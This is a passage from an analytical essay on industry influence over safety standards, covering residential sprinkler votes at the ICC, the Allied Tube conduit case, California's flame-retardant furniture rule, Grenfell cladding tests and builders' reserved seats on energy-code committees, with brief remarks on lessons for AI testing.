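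The IRC Fire Sprinkler Coalition, founded that year, grew to more than 100 organisations, including fire chiefs' and firefighters' associations and sprinkler manufacturers and installers. The coalition brought the proposal to Minneapolis in September 2008, again without a committee's support. This time 73% of voters supported it (1,282 to 470), according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Residential Fire Sprinklers Proposal Approved at ICC Hearing*.

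Walls & Ceilings' *Fire Sprinkler Mandate Sweeps to Victory* (2008) reported that 900 fire officials had suddenly arrived and added their votes. That number may be only an estimate. A leader of Virginia's home builders gave the same figure in the Center for Public Integrity's *Builders fight proposed home sprinkler requirement* (2009), but the International Code Council could not confirm it.

Builders tried to remove the rule at the ICC's next conference, in Baltimore in October 2009. The members rejected that proposal and two others that would have weakened the rule. Firehouse's *After ICC Vote, Fire Sprinkler Mandate Stands* describes firefighters arriving by van, bus, train and plane, including nearly two dozen from Raleigh, North Carolina.

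### Who paid for the voters

Both sides admitted paying for some people to attend. Jeff Shapiro, the coalition's director, told the Center for Public Integrity that the coalition had covered some firefighters' travel in 2008, but that he didn't know how many. He described this as a response to what builders had done at an earlier meeting. NAHB acknowledged helping state and local builders' associations pay for building officials' trips, according to Builder's *NAHB Contests ICC Vote Mandating Fire Sprinklers*.

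The sprinkler industry also had a commercial interest in the rule. In its trade association's magazine, the association's president told members struggling through the recession that once local governments adopted the rule, "it will create more sprinkler work" (NFSA, 2009).

The Washington Association of Building Officials (2008) made the more serious claims in a letter to the ICC's president a month after the Minneapolis vote. It alleged that the coalition had given hundreds of voters free travel, lodging and a reception, and that the sprinkler industry and the plumbers' union had supplied much of the money. It also alleged that some governments had cast more votes than their population allowed and that a consultant had voted on behalf of a client. The association represented public officials, so its complaint is harder to dismiss than one from builders. But it presented these points as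 allegations for the ICC to investigate, and the letter contains no receipts or names of sponsored voters.

Whether sponsored voters decided the result depends partly on how many there were. The sprinkler requirement needed a two-thirds majority, which meant 940 votes against the opponents' 470. Supporters had 342 more than that, so the requirement would have failed if 343 of them had stayed at home. If builders' money had brought in 50 of the opponents, and they too had stayed at home, it would have taken 443 missing supporters. The "hundreds" of sponsored voters could be more or fewer than either number, and some of them might have come at their own expense without sponsorship. The admissions therefore show that money brought people to the vote, but not that it decided the result.

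Shapiro said that everyone who took the coalition's money had signed a contract stating that they were not being asked to vote either way. This was a weak safeguard because the coalition could pay for firefighters who already wanted sprinklers, without changing anyone's mind. NAHB's defence, that the officials it helped had come for the whole set of hearings, was similarly weak because those officials could still vote on sprinklers.

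NAHB appealed on 30 October 2008, asking the ICC to set the vote aside and end the influence of outside funding. Firehouse's *National Association of Homebuilders Appeals Sprinkler Vote* quotes NAHB's complaint that the fire service had been "unfairly dominating the voting". The appeals board heard the appeal on 11 December and rejected it unanimously. The ICC's directors then did the same, as Occupational Health & Safety's *ICC Board Denies Home Fire Sprinkler Appeal* reports.

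The appeals board found no "material and significant irregularity of process or procedure", the test in the International Code Council (ICC) appeals policy, as quoted in a later ICC memo. ICC appeals concern only procedure, so the decision doesn't mean that the payments had no effect or that the sprinkler rule was a good one.

The ICC later restricted such payments. On a building-code forum, conarb reproduced the policy as it stood in 2010 in *Financial Assistance*. It allowed only the ICC, its chapters and government bodies to reimburse officials for taking part in ICC hearings. Its stated purpose was to reduce the effect of economic interests on the outcome.

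Such a ban is hard to enforce unless someone can see who paid for whom. The International Code Council's *ICC Board Denies IECC Voter Eligibility Challenges* (2011) shows that people soon alleged breaches of the funding policy at another hearing, though the ICC rejected their appeals. A published list of sponsors and sponsored voters in Minneapolis would have let anyone compare the total with 343. Online voting has since removed most of the reason to pay for travel, but a company can still fund a campaign to get sympathetic officials to vote.

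### What sprinklers do in a house fire

Heat from a fire opens the nearest sprinkler, and usually only that one. The water tends to keep the fire in the room where it started, which gives people elsewhere in the house time to leave. It may come too late for someone whose clothes are already burning.

The NFPA Journal (2024) compared fires in American homes with and without sprinklers from 2017 to 2021. For every 1,000 fires, homes with sprinklers had 89% fewer deaths, 31% fewer injuries to residents and 48% fewer injuries to firefighters. Their average property loss was 55% lower. The difference was smaller for residents' injuries than for deaths partly because people often hurt themselves in fires too small to set off a sprinkler, or while trying to put a fire out before the sprinklers opened.

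These differences may exaggerate what a sprinkler would do in a new house. The NFPA counts apartment fires as home fires, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Fire Fight* notes that sprinklers have been common in apartment buildings since the 1990s. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) reports that the fire death rate in modern apartment buildings is less than a quarter of the rate in modern single-family houses. Sprinklers may explain part of that gap, but so may other features of the buildings or differences between their residents. ProPublica also notes that the NFPA receives money from sprinkler manufacturers.

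Some places required sprinklers in houses long before the ICC did. Prince George's County, Maryland, has required them since 1992. By 2016 its fire department had recorded no deaths in houses with sprinklers and at least 55 in one- and two-family homes without them. The houses with sprinklers were mostly newer, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the evidence is consistent, and sprinklers very probably save lives. It is much less clear how many they would save in new houses that already have smoke alarms, and at what cost.

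### The 2007 cost-benefit analysis

The best-known attempt to answer this is *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (Butry, Brown and Fuller, 2007), which NIST produced a year before the Minneapolis vote with funding from the US Fire Administration, a federal agency. A 1984 study by the same institute had suggested that home sprinklers were not worth their cost. The 2007 study concluded that they now were, because the systems had become cheaper and better.

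They compared a house that had only smoke alarms with one that had sprinklers as well. About 36 in every 10,000 houses caught fire each year, and 82 people died in every 10,000 fires in houses with only smoke alarms. The chance of a death in a given house in a given year was therefore

0.0036 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.00003,

or about three deaths a year per 100,000 houses. The economists assumed that sprinklers would prevent all of these deaths and valued each life at $7.94 million, which comes to roughly $234 per house per year. Over 30 years, with later benefits discounted, that was worth about $3,700.

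| Two-storey house of 3,338 square feet | 2005 dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 3,726 |
| Injuries prevented | 225 |
| Uninsured losses prevented | 96 |
| Lower insurance premiums | 948 |
| Cost of installation | −2,075 |
| Net benefit | 2,919 |

The net benefit was higher for smaller houses because the system cost less and the estimated benefits stayed the same. It reached $4,166 for a single-storey house. When the economists varied their assumptions, the net benefit for the two-storey house stayed above $700.

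Most of the benefit depends on the assumption that sprinklers prevent every death. Butry and colleagues assumed this because the data for 2002 to 2005 recorded no deaths in houses with both smoke alarms and sprinklers. But few of the houses that caught fire had sprinklers. Dividing the national estimates by the multipliers used to produce them leaves only about 356 actual reports of fires in houses with both. At the death rate for houses with only smoke alarms, that many fires would cause about three deaths. If sprinklers only halved the risk, the chance of seeing no deaths would still be more than one in five. Butry and colleagues also warned readers not to assume that sprinklers caused the whole difference, since the houses may have differed in other ways.

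The cost estimate was also favourable to sprinklers. It assumed the cheapest type of system, which shares the cold-water pipes, and that homeowners would do their own inspections. That brought the price down to between 62 and 84 cents per square foot. Other estimates are higher:

| Estimate | Cost per square foot | Cost for 2,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2007 (in 2005 dollars) | $0.62–$0.84 | $1,240–$1,680 |
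| Boulder City, Nevada, 2025 | $1.21–$1.51 | $2,420–$3,020 |
| North Carolina fire marshal, national range | $1.35–$3.66 | $2,700–$7,320 |
| Colorado home builders, 2026 | About $4.50 | About $9,000 |

The Nevada figures come from Applied Analysis' *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (2025), a draft report for the city, and the national range comes from the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's *Did you know…*. Builders tend to give higher prices than sprinkler supporters do, but location evidently matters too. The local builders' association supplied the $1.51 figure for Nevada, which is a third of what builders in Colorado report.

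### The builders' case

The Colorado Association of Home Builders' *Fire Sprinklers in Single-Family Homes* (2026) argues that modern houses are already safe. It cites NFPA data showing that 99.59% of people survive a home fire when the home has only hardwired smoke alarms, and says that sprinklers would raise this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Supporters say instead that sprinklers prevent most deaths. Both claims can be true because few people die in these fires even without sprinklers. If 0.41% die, saving another 0.3% of people would prevent almost three-quarters of the deaths.

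The builders' better argument is that new houses have fewer fatal fires. Of 54 fatal accidental home fires in Colorado between 2019 and 2024, only one was in a house built after 2008. That count does not adjust for new houses being a minority of all houses, but Pew Charitable Trusts also reports that the fire death rate in houses built since 2010 is a third of the rate in those built before 1970.

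The new houses may not stay that safe. Wiring ages, and people stop replacing their smoke alarms. New houses also tend to burn faster once a fire takes hold, because of their open floor plans and lightweight beams. An engineer at Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety company, told ProPublica that people now have three or four minutes before everything in a room ignites, compared with about 17 in the 1970s.

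The Colorado builders also point to Maryland, where fire deaths rose from 54 in 2012, when the state's sprinkler requirement took effect, to 73 in 2024. NFSA's *Maryland Leads by Example* (2025) replies that most of the deaths were in older homes without sprinklers, and that the state recorded none in homes with them. The reply is correct, since a rule for new houses can't prevent fires in old ones. But the absence of deaths in homes with sprinklers is weak evidence unless we know how many people live in such homes and how old the homes are.

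The lower risk in new houses greatly weakens NIST's result. If a new house has only a third of the fire losses that NIST assumed, the benefits for the two-storey house fall to about $2,300, including the insurance discount, and the net benefit falls from $2,919 to about $220. Without the discount, the sprinklers cost about $730 more than they are worth. Dividing by three probably overstates the difference, because Pew compared new houses with the oldest ones, not the average. But insurers' discounts vary, and the Colorado builders say they are minimal or nonexistent.

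Higher installation costs would matter even more. NIST's estimate of the benefits is about $8,100 per house in 2025 dollars, while Colorado builders report paying at least $12,000. At that price, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits even if sprinklers prevented every death.

Applied Analysis reran NIST's model for Boulder City and found a net cost of $1,570 per house. The town had recorded no fire deaths in ten years, so the consultants put the value of preventing deaths at zero. This was a mistake, because the town had only 48 house fires in that time, too few to show that the risk was zero. At the national death rate, 48 fires would cause about 0.4 deaths. When the consultants used fire and death rates from the surrounding county instead, the net cost fell to $168. With a lower price, based on installers' estimates, the sprinklers produced a net benefit of $425.

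The rule looks worthwhile where installation is cheap and poor value where it costs several dollars per square foot. This difference is a reasonable argument for letting states or cities decide, but it doesn't justify calling the rule a fraud, even though the people who promoted it expected to profit.

### What happened in the states

Shapiro said in 2009 that the ICC's decision had "changed the burden of proof", because opponents would have to explain why the national standard was wrong. Builders opposed the requirement, and an ICC vice president told ProPublica she could not recall such a wide national campaign to remove a provision from the code.

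Idaho, North Dakota and Texas had passed laws against the sprinkler requirement by July 2009. According to CBS News, Texas legislators attached a ban on city sprinkler rules to a bill about licensing plumbers. A 2021 law, quoted in a later bill before the Texas Legislature, also covers counties and emergency services districts. The Arizona Legislature's ban, *9-807. Mandated fire sprinklers in certain residences prohibited*, exempts ordinances that cities adopted before 31 December 2009. That should protect Scottsdale's 1986 ordinance, which the city credited with saving 13 lives by 2001.

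NAHB (2019) counted 46 states that had removed the requirement, though 20 of them let local governments impose it. The rule was defeated in the legislature in 22 states and during code adoption in another 22. Only California and Maryland had kept it in full. NAHB still helps local associations resist the rule. Its campaign page, *Fire Sprinklers*, offers answers to paste into letters and examples of legislative wording.

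ProPublica found that industry groups had helped block the sprinkler rule in at least 25 states by 2016, and it described how they did so in South Carolina. The state's building codes council adopted the rule in February 2010. Builders told legislators that it would price 17,000 families out of the market, a figure from a university economist who belonged to their association. The state House of Representatives voted 89 to 19 to block the rule, and South Carolina kept its 2006 codes until 2012. An official of the builders' association said "we won a battle we weren't supposed to win" and credited the association's political donations.

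The council voted for sprinklers again in 2012, by six to three. Adolf Zubia, the state fire marshal who had persuaded it, says Governor Nikki Haley's office then pushed him to resign. The council reversed its decision. Haley's aides had checked possible council members with the builders' chief lobbyist, who wrote back about one group, "All three guys are good with us." Haley's spokeswoman said the governor wanted families to decide for themselves and that the appointees were qualified.

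The South Carolina case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything documented in Minneapolis. The builders acted deliberately, officials changed the policy, and emails and the builders' statements connect their actions to the change. The remaining condition is that the change went against the public interest, which depends on what sprinklers cost in South Carolina and how many deaths they would have prevented. The builders may have used their influence to defeat a rule that wasn't worth its cost. The figure of 17,000 families doesn't settle this because it covers only the cost.

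State requirements have changed little since 2019. The Home Fire Sprinkler Coalition (2025) lists only California, Maryland and Washington, D.C., as requiring sprinklers in all new homes. In 2026 the NFPA's president also told Governing that California and Maryland were the only states with the latest requirement (*Building and Fire Safety Codes Save Lives. Why Are States Weakening Them?*). New York's code council considered a requirement, which the state's builders opposed (NAHB, *New York State Builders Association Challenges Proposed Fire Sprinkler Mandate*, 2024). The council then dropped it, according to *Residential Fire Sprinkler Mandate* by LIBI, a Long Island builders' group. New York builders must still tell buyers what sprinklers cost and what they do.

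The dispute has also spread to buildings with three or four homes. *Legislative Trends* (Hugo and Garrido, 2025) describes several states that have moved these buildings from the ICC's general building code to its simpler residential code, or are considering it. If a state has removed the sprinkler requirement from its residential code, this move could end the requirement for these buildings too. In Kansas, *HB 2739* (Kansas Legislature, 2025–26 session) would extend the state's ban on local sprinkler rules from buildings with two homes to those with four.

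The states' different choices could produce better evidence than voters had in 2008. California and Maryland have required sprinklers for well over a decade, while builders in most other states have put up millions of houses without them. Researchers could compare fire deaths in houses of the same age and type, and check what builders in each state actually paid. In 2016 ProPublica found no independent national study that had settled how much safer sprinklers make a house, partly because no organisation tracked every house fire or recorded the age of the buildings that burned.

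## Steel conduit, flame retardants and cladding: rules and tests that protected products

Sprinklers save lives, so the argument over them was mostly about cost. The companies in the next three disputes had weaker evidence for their products. American steel producers brought in voters to keep a rival product out of a code, chemical companies defended a furniture rule with misleading evidence, and British cladding manufacturers hid or misused test results.

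### Steel producers fill a meeting

Electrical conduit is the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel. The company Carlon had begun to sell conduit made of PVC plastic, which bends easily and costs less to install. But PVC conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and both sides in a later lawsuit agreed that this worry had a scientific basis.

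Carlon needed the NFPA to approve its product in the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt with little or no change. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), many insurers also refused to cover buildings that didn't follow the code, and many contractors wouldn't use a product it left out.

The NFPA's specialist panel rejected plastic conduit at first, then approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more evidence and field demonstrations. But the proposal still had to pass at the NFPA's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where a simple majority of the members present would decide and the one-third cap on committee seats didn't apply.

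Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to bring as many voters to the meeting as they could. The federal appeals court in New York described the effort in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). Allied signed up 155 people, including sales agents, staff from divisions that didn't sell conduit, and a sales director's wife. Together, the steel companies spent more than $100,000 to recruit 230 voters. Allied gave its voters boxed lunches and assigned seats, and told them to "stay nailed to their seats". Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their objections to plastic conduit.

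The members sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, the steel companies would have lost by 390 to 164 without them. The companies would have lost even if only five recruits had stayed at home. The 2008 sprinkler vote is harder to judge because nobody published the number of sponsored voters.

The manager in charge of Carlon's proposal had also misunderstood the rules. Until about 18 April, he or she believed that members at the meeting couldn't vote to send it back to the panel. By then it was too late to recruit new members, who had to wait 30 days before they could vote. Carlon sought support from the rest of the plastics industry and from fire marshals, but only four of its own employees and agents were due to attend. It might have won if it too had packed the meeting with supporters, but winning that way wouldn't have shown whether the conduit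 was safe.

The NFPA's board rejected Carlon's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The NFPA then changed its rules to prevent a repeat. It approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. The vote delayed approval by one edition for low buildings and probably by up to two for taller ones. Concern about fumes in high-rise fires may explain the longer delay for taller buildings, but it was a poor reason to keep plastic conduit out of a two-storey house.

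### Why the Supreme Court did not treat this as lobbying

Carlon's parent company, Indian Head, sued Allied in October 1981 under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's process, and it awarded $3.8 million for lost profits. American antitrust law triples such awards, so Allied faced damages of $11.4 million, about a hundred times what the recruits had cost.

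The trial judge set the verdict aside, relying on a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The Supreme Court had held in that case that companies may campaign together for a law even if they want it to hurt a rival. The judge thought the same protection applied here, because so many governments adopted the NFPA's code that the NFPA was "akin to a legislature". The appeals court restored the verdict in 1987, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 1988 by seven votes to two.

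Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, pointed out that no government had given the NFPA official authority and that some of its voters had money at stake. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise, but they don't presume this of a private company.

Allied's better argument was that changing the code was the most effective way to change the law. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this had "some force", but held that a lawful aim doesn't protect every method of pursuing it. Competitors can't agree on a price merely because they hope a regulator will adopt it, and bribing an official is illegal even if it works. Antitrust law allows competitors to write standards together only on the understanding that the process will be nonpartisan and will benefit competition. Allied had supplied many of the NFPA's voters itself, rather than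 only trying to persuade them.

The Court also held that following the NFPA's rules was no defence. If it were, an association could protect its members from antitrust law by writing weak rules. Allied remained free to give the NFPA accurate evidence about toxic fumes or to lobby state governments directly. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had likewise told the appeals court, in the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, that giving a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product would generally be lawful.

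Justice Byron White, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling, feared that the people who knew most about a product would stop helping to write standards, because a company that honestly warned a committee about a rival's product might later have to defend its motives to a jury. The majority replied that the ruling covered interested parties who take part in the decision, not those who only argue their case. White's worry was reasonable, but manufacturers evidently didn't abandon the NFPA, since they still sit on its committees. It is harder to know how many of them now keep quiet about a competitor's faults.

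The ruling is narrow in two ways. The jury had awarded damages only for the sales Carlon lost because the code excluded its product, not for harm caused by governments adopting the code into law. The Court also distinguished the NFPA from bodies whose members have expertise but no economic interest in the outcome. The ruling is therefore less of a threat to the ICC's final votes.

### A standards body's own liability

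Carlon dropped its claim against the NFPA, so its case didn't test whether a standards body is responsible for what its members do. The U.S. Supreme Court had answered that question six years earlier in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that shuts off the fuel when the water in a boiler falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's major customers with a version that included a time delay.

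John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that it was not. The reasoning in the reply was faulty, because a device mounted high enough on the boiler could shut off the fuel in time even with a delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

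ASME later investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit.

The Court held ASME liable because the officials had appeared to speak for it, even if they had acted only to help their employers. ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. If it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its committees were doing.

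Congress has since reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies. A 2004 law requires courts to judge standard setting by weighing its effects on competition, and it spares standards bodies from triple damages in private lawsuits if they have notified the federal antitrust authorities (Competition Policy International, 2019).

These cases give American standards bodies a good reason to stop one company from using a standard against another. The cases offer less protection when the companies agree. If AI developers voted for a safety test that all their models could easily pass, no competitor would lose sales, and people later harmed by one of those models would struggle to show that the test had damaged competition.

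### The campaign for California's furniture rule

In 1975 California adopted Technical Bulletin 117, a state furniture regulation that was not part of a model building code. It required the foam inside furniture to withstand a candle-like flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants, up to two pounds in a large sofa. Many companies made all their furniture to the Californian standard, so the chemicals ended up in homes across the country.

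In May 2012 the Chicago Tribune began publishing an investigation of how two industries had promoted the rule (collected in Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne, 2012, *Finalist*). Cigarette companies were the first to promote it. Smouldering cigarettes cause more furniture fires than anything else, and the companies preferred less flammable furniture to a law requiring cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them.

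Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobby group, helped to organise the National Association of State Fire Marshals in 1989. He was its volunteer legislative consultant, but the Tobacco Institute paid him $200 an hour for several years. The marshals petitioned for a federal rule on flame-retardant furniture in 1992. They also criticised the details of tests that government scientists had developed to identify safer cigarettes. This helped the tobacco industry, because the lack of a standard test had delayed cigarette bills in 12 states.

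Tom Brace, a founder of the marshals' association, told the Tribune that the group made its own decisions, though he regretted taking the tobacco industry's money. He hadn't known in the early days that the industry was paying Sparber. This complicates Friesen's case for trusting officials with the final vote, because the marshals were public officials with nothing to sell, yet they took much of their advice from Sparber while the industry was paying him.

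Once states began to require safer cigarettes, the tobacco companies no longer had a reason to promote flame-retardant furniture. Sparber went to work for the chemical manufacturers. The three largest makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, were the only members of a group called Citizens for Fire Safety. The group described itself as a coalition that included firefighters, doctors and community activists. It took in about $17 million between 2008 and 2010 and spent most of its money on lobbying and politics.

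The group's star witness was David Heimbach, a retired burn surgeon. In 2011 he told Californian legislators about a seven-week-old girl who died after a candle set fire to a pillow that contained no flame retardants. The candle mattered because the state's rule tested foam with a similar flame. Heimbach had also told legislators in California and Alaska about other babies who burned to death. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that Roe checked 16 years of medical examiner's records and found no death that matched the descriptions.

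Heimbach told the Tribune that the testimony was "an anecdotal story" and that he hadn't been under oath. His lawyer later said he had changed details to protect a patient's privacy. Protecting privacy might explain a different age, but not the candle and untreated pillow in the story.

### What the fire tests showed

The chemical companies often cited a government study from the 1980s. Researchers had burned a room of furnishings that contained flame retardants and a similar room of untreated furnishings, and found that people in the treated room would have 15 times as long to escape. But the study used far more of the chemicals than ordinary furniture contains. Its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, said such amounts made sense for aircraft or naval ships, where cost matters less, and that the industry had "grossly distorted" the findings.

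In a more realistic comparison, federal scientists held a small flame to two upholstered chairs, one with flame retardants in the foam and one without. Both were ablaze within four minutes. The fabric on a real chair usually catches fire first, and its flame is much larger than a candle's, so foam can pass the 12-second test and still do little to slow a fire. That test also simulated a candle flame, although most of the danger came from cigarettes.

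Some of the industry's other evidence was even weaker. A series of industry-funded studies argued that flame retardants in televisions saved lives and money, relying largely on a Swedish report of eight television fires in western Stockholm over two years. From that report, the researchers estimated that Europe had 165 television fires a year per million sets. They put the American rate at five per million and attributed the difference to flame retardants in American sets.

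Eight fires are too few for a precise estimate, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 to 1. The bigger problem is that one part of Stockholm may not resemble the rest of Europe, and European and American televisions may have differed in other ways. The Swedish report's author objected to the extrapolation. Margaret Simonson, who led the later studies, replied that British research had found similar rates in several European countries.

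After the Tribune's first articles, the industry promoted a new paper by Matthew Blais, the director of fire technology at a Texas laboratory. Callahan and colleagues found that the paper's main evidence was a test result that Blais's own staff had discarded as an outlier. Blais had also described a fabric made for theatre curtains as common in furniture. The data contained only seven direct comparisons of treated and untreated foam, and in four of them the fire spread faster in the treated foam. Blais defended the conclusions and said that further tests were under way. The seven comparisons don't support a claim that the chemicals help a lot, though they are too few to show that the chemicals never help.

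The chemicals may also have harmed people's health. They escape from furniture into household dust, which small children swallow when they play on the floor. Scientists have linked some of the chemicals to cancer, infertility and developmental problems. The manufacturers said their products were safe, though they had withdrawn several earlier ones because of health concerns.

State senator Mark Leno had spent five years trying to change the rule through legislation but lost each time to the chemical lobby. Six weeks after the Tribune's first article, Governor Jerry Brown told the state agency responsible to rewrite it. The furniture makers' trade association supported him. The new rule, adopted in 2013, replaced the flame test on foam with tests of whether furniture resists a smouldering cigarette. Manufacturers had to comply from January 2015 and could do so without adding flame retardants.

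This campaign doesn't neatly fit Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the test looks for a shift in policy. California's regulators had adopted the rule in good faith, to reduce deaths from cigarette fires, and the companies kept it in place despite later evidence against it.

### Combustible cladding and Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry led by Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. He concluded that one very significant reason the tower had combustible cladding was "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold it (quoted in the NZ Herald).

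The inquiry found that Arconic's panels, which had a polyethylene core, were by far the largest contributor to the fire. According to Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*, the inquiry called them "extremely dangerous" when folded into box-like cassettes. Arconic had commissioned fire tests on the panels and got very poor results. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* reports that Arconic didn't give these results to the BBA, a private company that certifies building products. The BBA then made statements about the panels that Arconic knew were false and misleading. The Independent reported that Arconic denied concealing information from any certification body, customer or member of the public.

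Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, wanted to sell a product called RS5000 for buildings taller than 18 metres. The British test for this, BS 8414, burns a full-scale section of wall with the whole cladding system attached. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, Celotex failed its first attempt in February 2014, when the outer board cracked and let the flames reach the insulation. For the second attempt, it added fire-resistant boards to stop the cracking, and the system passed. Neither the official test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the extra boards.

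Even an accurate report would not have shown that RS5000 was safe behind other panels, because the test covers a particular combination of materials. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that Celotex mentioned this limitation only in the small print. The inquiry found that Celotex presented RS5000 as suitable for Grenfell although it knew this wasn't true. It also found that Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, had misled the market about its product's limitations. Celotex said it had improved its marketing since the fire, according to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*.

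The Building Research Establishment (BRE) wrote the misleading report and ran the site where Celotex did its tests. It had been the government's national building laboratory until its privatisation in 1997. The inquiry found that the BRE was "complicit" in Celotex's deception and had put its commercial interests ahead of rigour. It also criticised the BBA's "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers", according to Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*. Both organisations had a reason to keep manufacturers happy, and the same could be true of outside testers whom AI developers choose and pay.

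The government had years of warning. After a fire in 2009 killed six people at Lakanal House, another London tower block, a coroner asked ministers to clarify the official guidance on how fire spreads over outside walls. They still hadn't published a revised version when Grenfell burned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* devotes one chapter to the response to Lakanal House and another to the warnings about combustible cladding. According to the International Bar Association's *Grenfell report*, the government resisted repeated calls from the fire sector to improve the rules. At the time, it was requiring departments to remove one regulation, and later three, for each new one they introduced. The existing rules were weak enough for manufacturers to exploit without having to weaken them.

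### How each case came to light

| Case | What the companies did | Who exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel conduit | Recruited 230 voters for one meeting | A rival, through a lawsuit | 17 months from the vote to the lawsuit, and eight years to the final ruling |
| Flame retardants | Funded a supposed citizens' group and promoted misleading evidence | Newspaper reporters | About 28 years from the first documented tobacco strategy, in 1984 |
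| Cladding | Withheld bad results and misdescribed a test | A public inquiry, after 72 deaths | Ten years from Celotex's tests to the final report |

Carlon knew about the packed meeting almost at once, and its millions of dollars in lost profits gave it a reason to sue. A family with a treated sofa had no comparable way to find out what was in the foam or who had paid for the testimony. Residents of Grenfell Tower could not have known about the boards missing from a laboratory's report. The Tribune's reporters learned much of what they knew about Sparber from 13 million tobacco industry documents, which cigarette companies had released after states sued them over the cost of treating smokers.

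Better voting rules could have stopped the steel companies. For example, the NFPA could have required new members to wait a year before voting, instead of 30 days. This wouldn't have stopped the flame retardant or cladding companies, because they didn't rely on packing a vote. A committee with no industry members could still have trusted Heimbach's story or the BRE's report. The BBA needed Arconic's failed tests, and Celotex's customers needed a full description of the wall that had passed the test.

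## What happened to the energy code when its voters changed

The steel companies needed to win only one vote. The ICC's energy code, the International Energy Conservation Code, gives a longer record of how voting rules affect results, because the people who decide it have changed several times and federal analysts have estimated how much each edition saves. The code covers features such as insulation, windows, lighting and airtightness. House builders pay for these improvements first, and residents get the lower bills.

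### The house builders' reserved seats

In October 2019 the New York Times revealed that a written agreement with the ICC guaranteed NAHB four of the 11 voting seats on two powerful committees (Flavelle, 2019, *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*).

The environmental law firm Earthjustice had found the agreement about two years earlier. Many members of the ICC's board work for states or cities and are subject to open-records laws, so Earthjustice sent them requests for information. Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* reports that the ICC eventually let Earthjustice lawyer Timothy Ballo read the document and take notes. In return for the seats, NAHB had promised a "clear and definitive statement of support" for the ICC's residential code wherever a government was considering it.

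The International Code Council (2021) confirmed in a letter to three members of Congress that it and the NAHB signed the agreement on 9 February 2002 and amended it on 28 September 2005. Some reports, such as HuffPost's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* (2021), date it to 2011. The agreement covered the residential code and mostly put an existing arrangement in writing, since NAHB members had already made up a third of the committee that wrote the first edition in 2000, as Wardell notes in *Code Builders*.

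In 2010, officials voted to make the energy rules in the two codes identical, and the ICC created a single committee for both (*ICC Board Action Shapes Code Development Future*, 2011). In May 2011, the ICC's board decided that the agreement on NAHB's share of the seats applied to that committee too.

The ICC's letter of February 2021 is the latest public confirmation that the agreement was in force. A month later the ICC changed how it writes the energy code, so the promise of a third of the seats probably no longer covers that code. Under a separate clause, the builders get one seat on any committee that writes construction standards for houses, and this may well apply to the new energy committees.

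Other groups have similar deals. The American Gas Association proposes half the members of the fuel gas committee, and the pool industry's association nominates a third of the swimming pool committee. Fire chiefs and state fire marshals each have two places on the fire code committee.

### What four votes out of eleven can do

The committee has 12 members, but the chair votes only to break a tie, so a proposal needs six of 11 votes. If all four NAHB members oppose it, the builders need only two allies among the other seven to defeat it. If one of those seven is absent, one ally is enough to produce a five-five tie, which the chair breaks.

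This advantage can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of passing. If each of the other seven members independently had a 70% chance of supporting a proposal that the builders oppose, it would get the six votes it needs about 33% of the time. If all 11 members had that same chance of supporting it, it would pass about 92% of the time.

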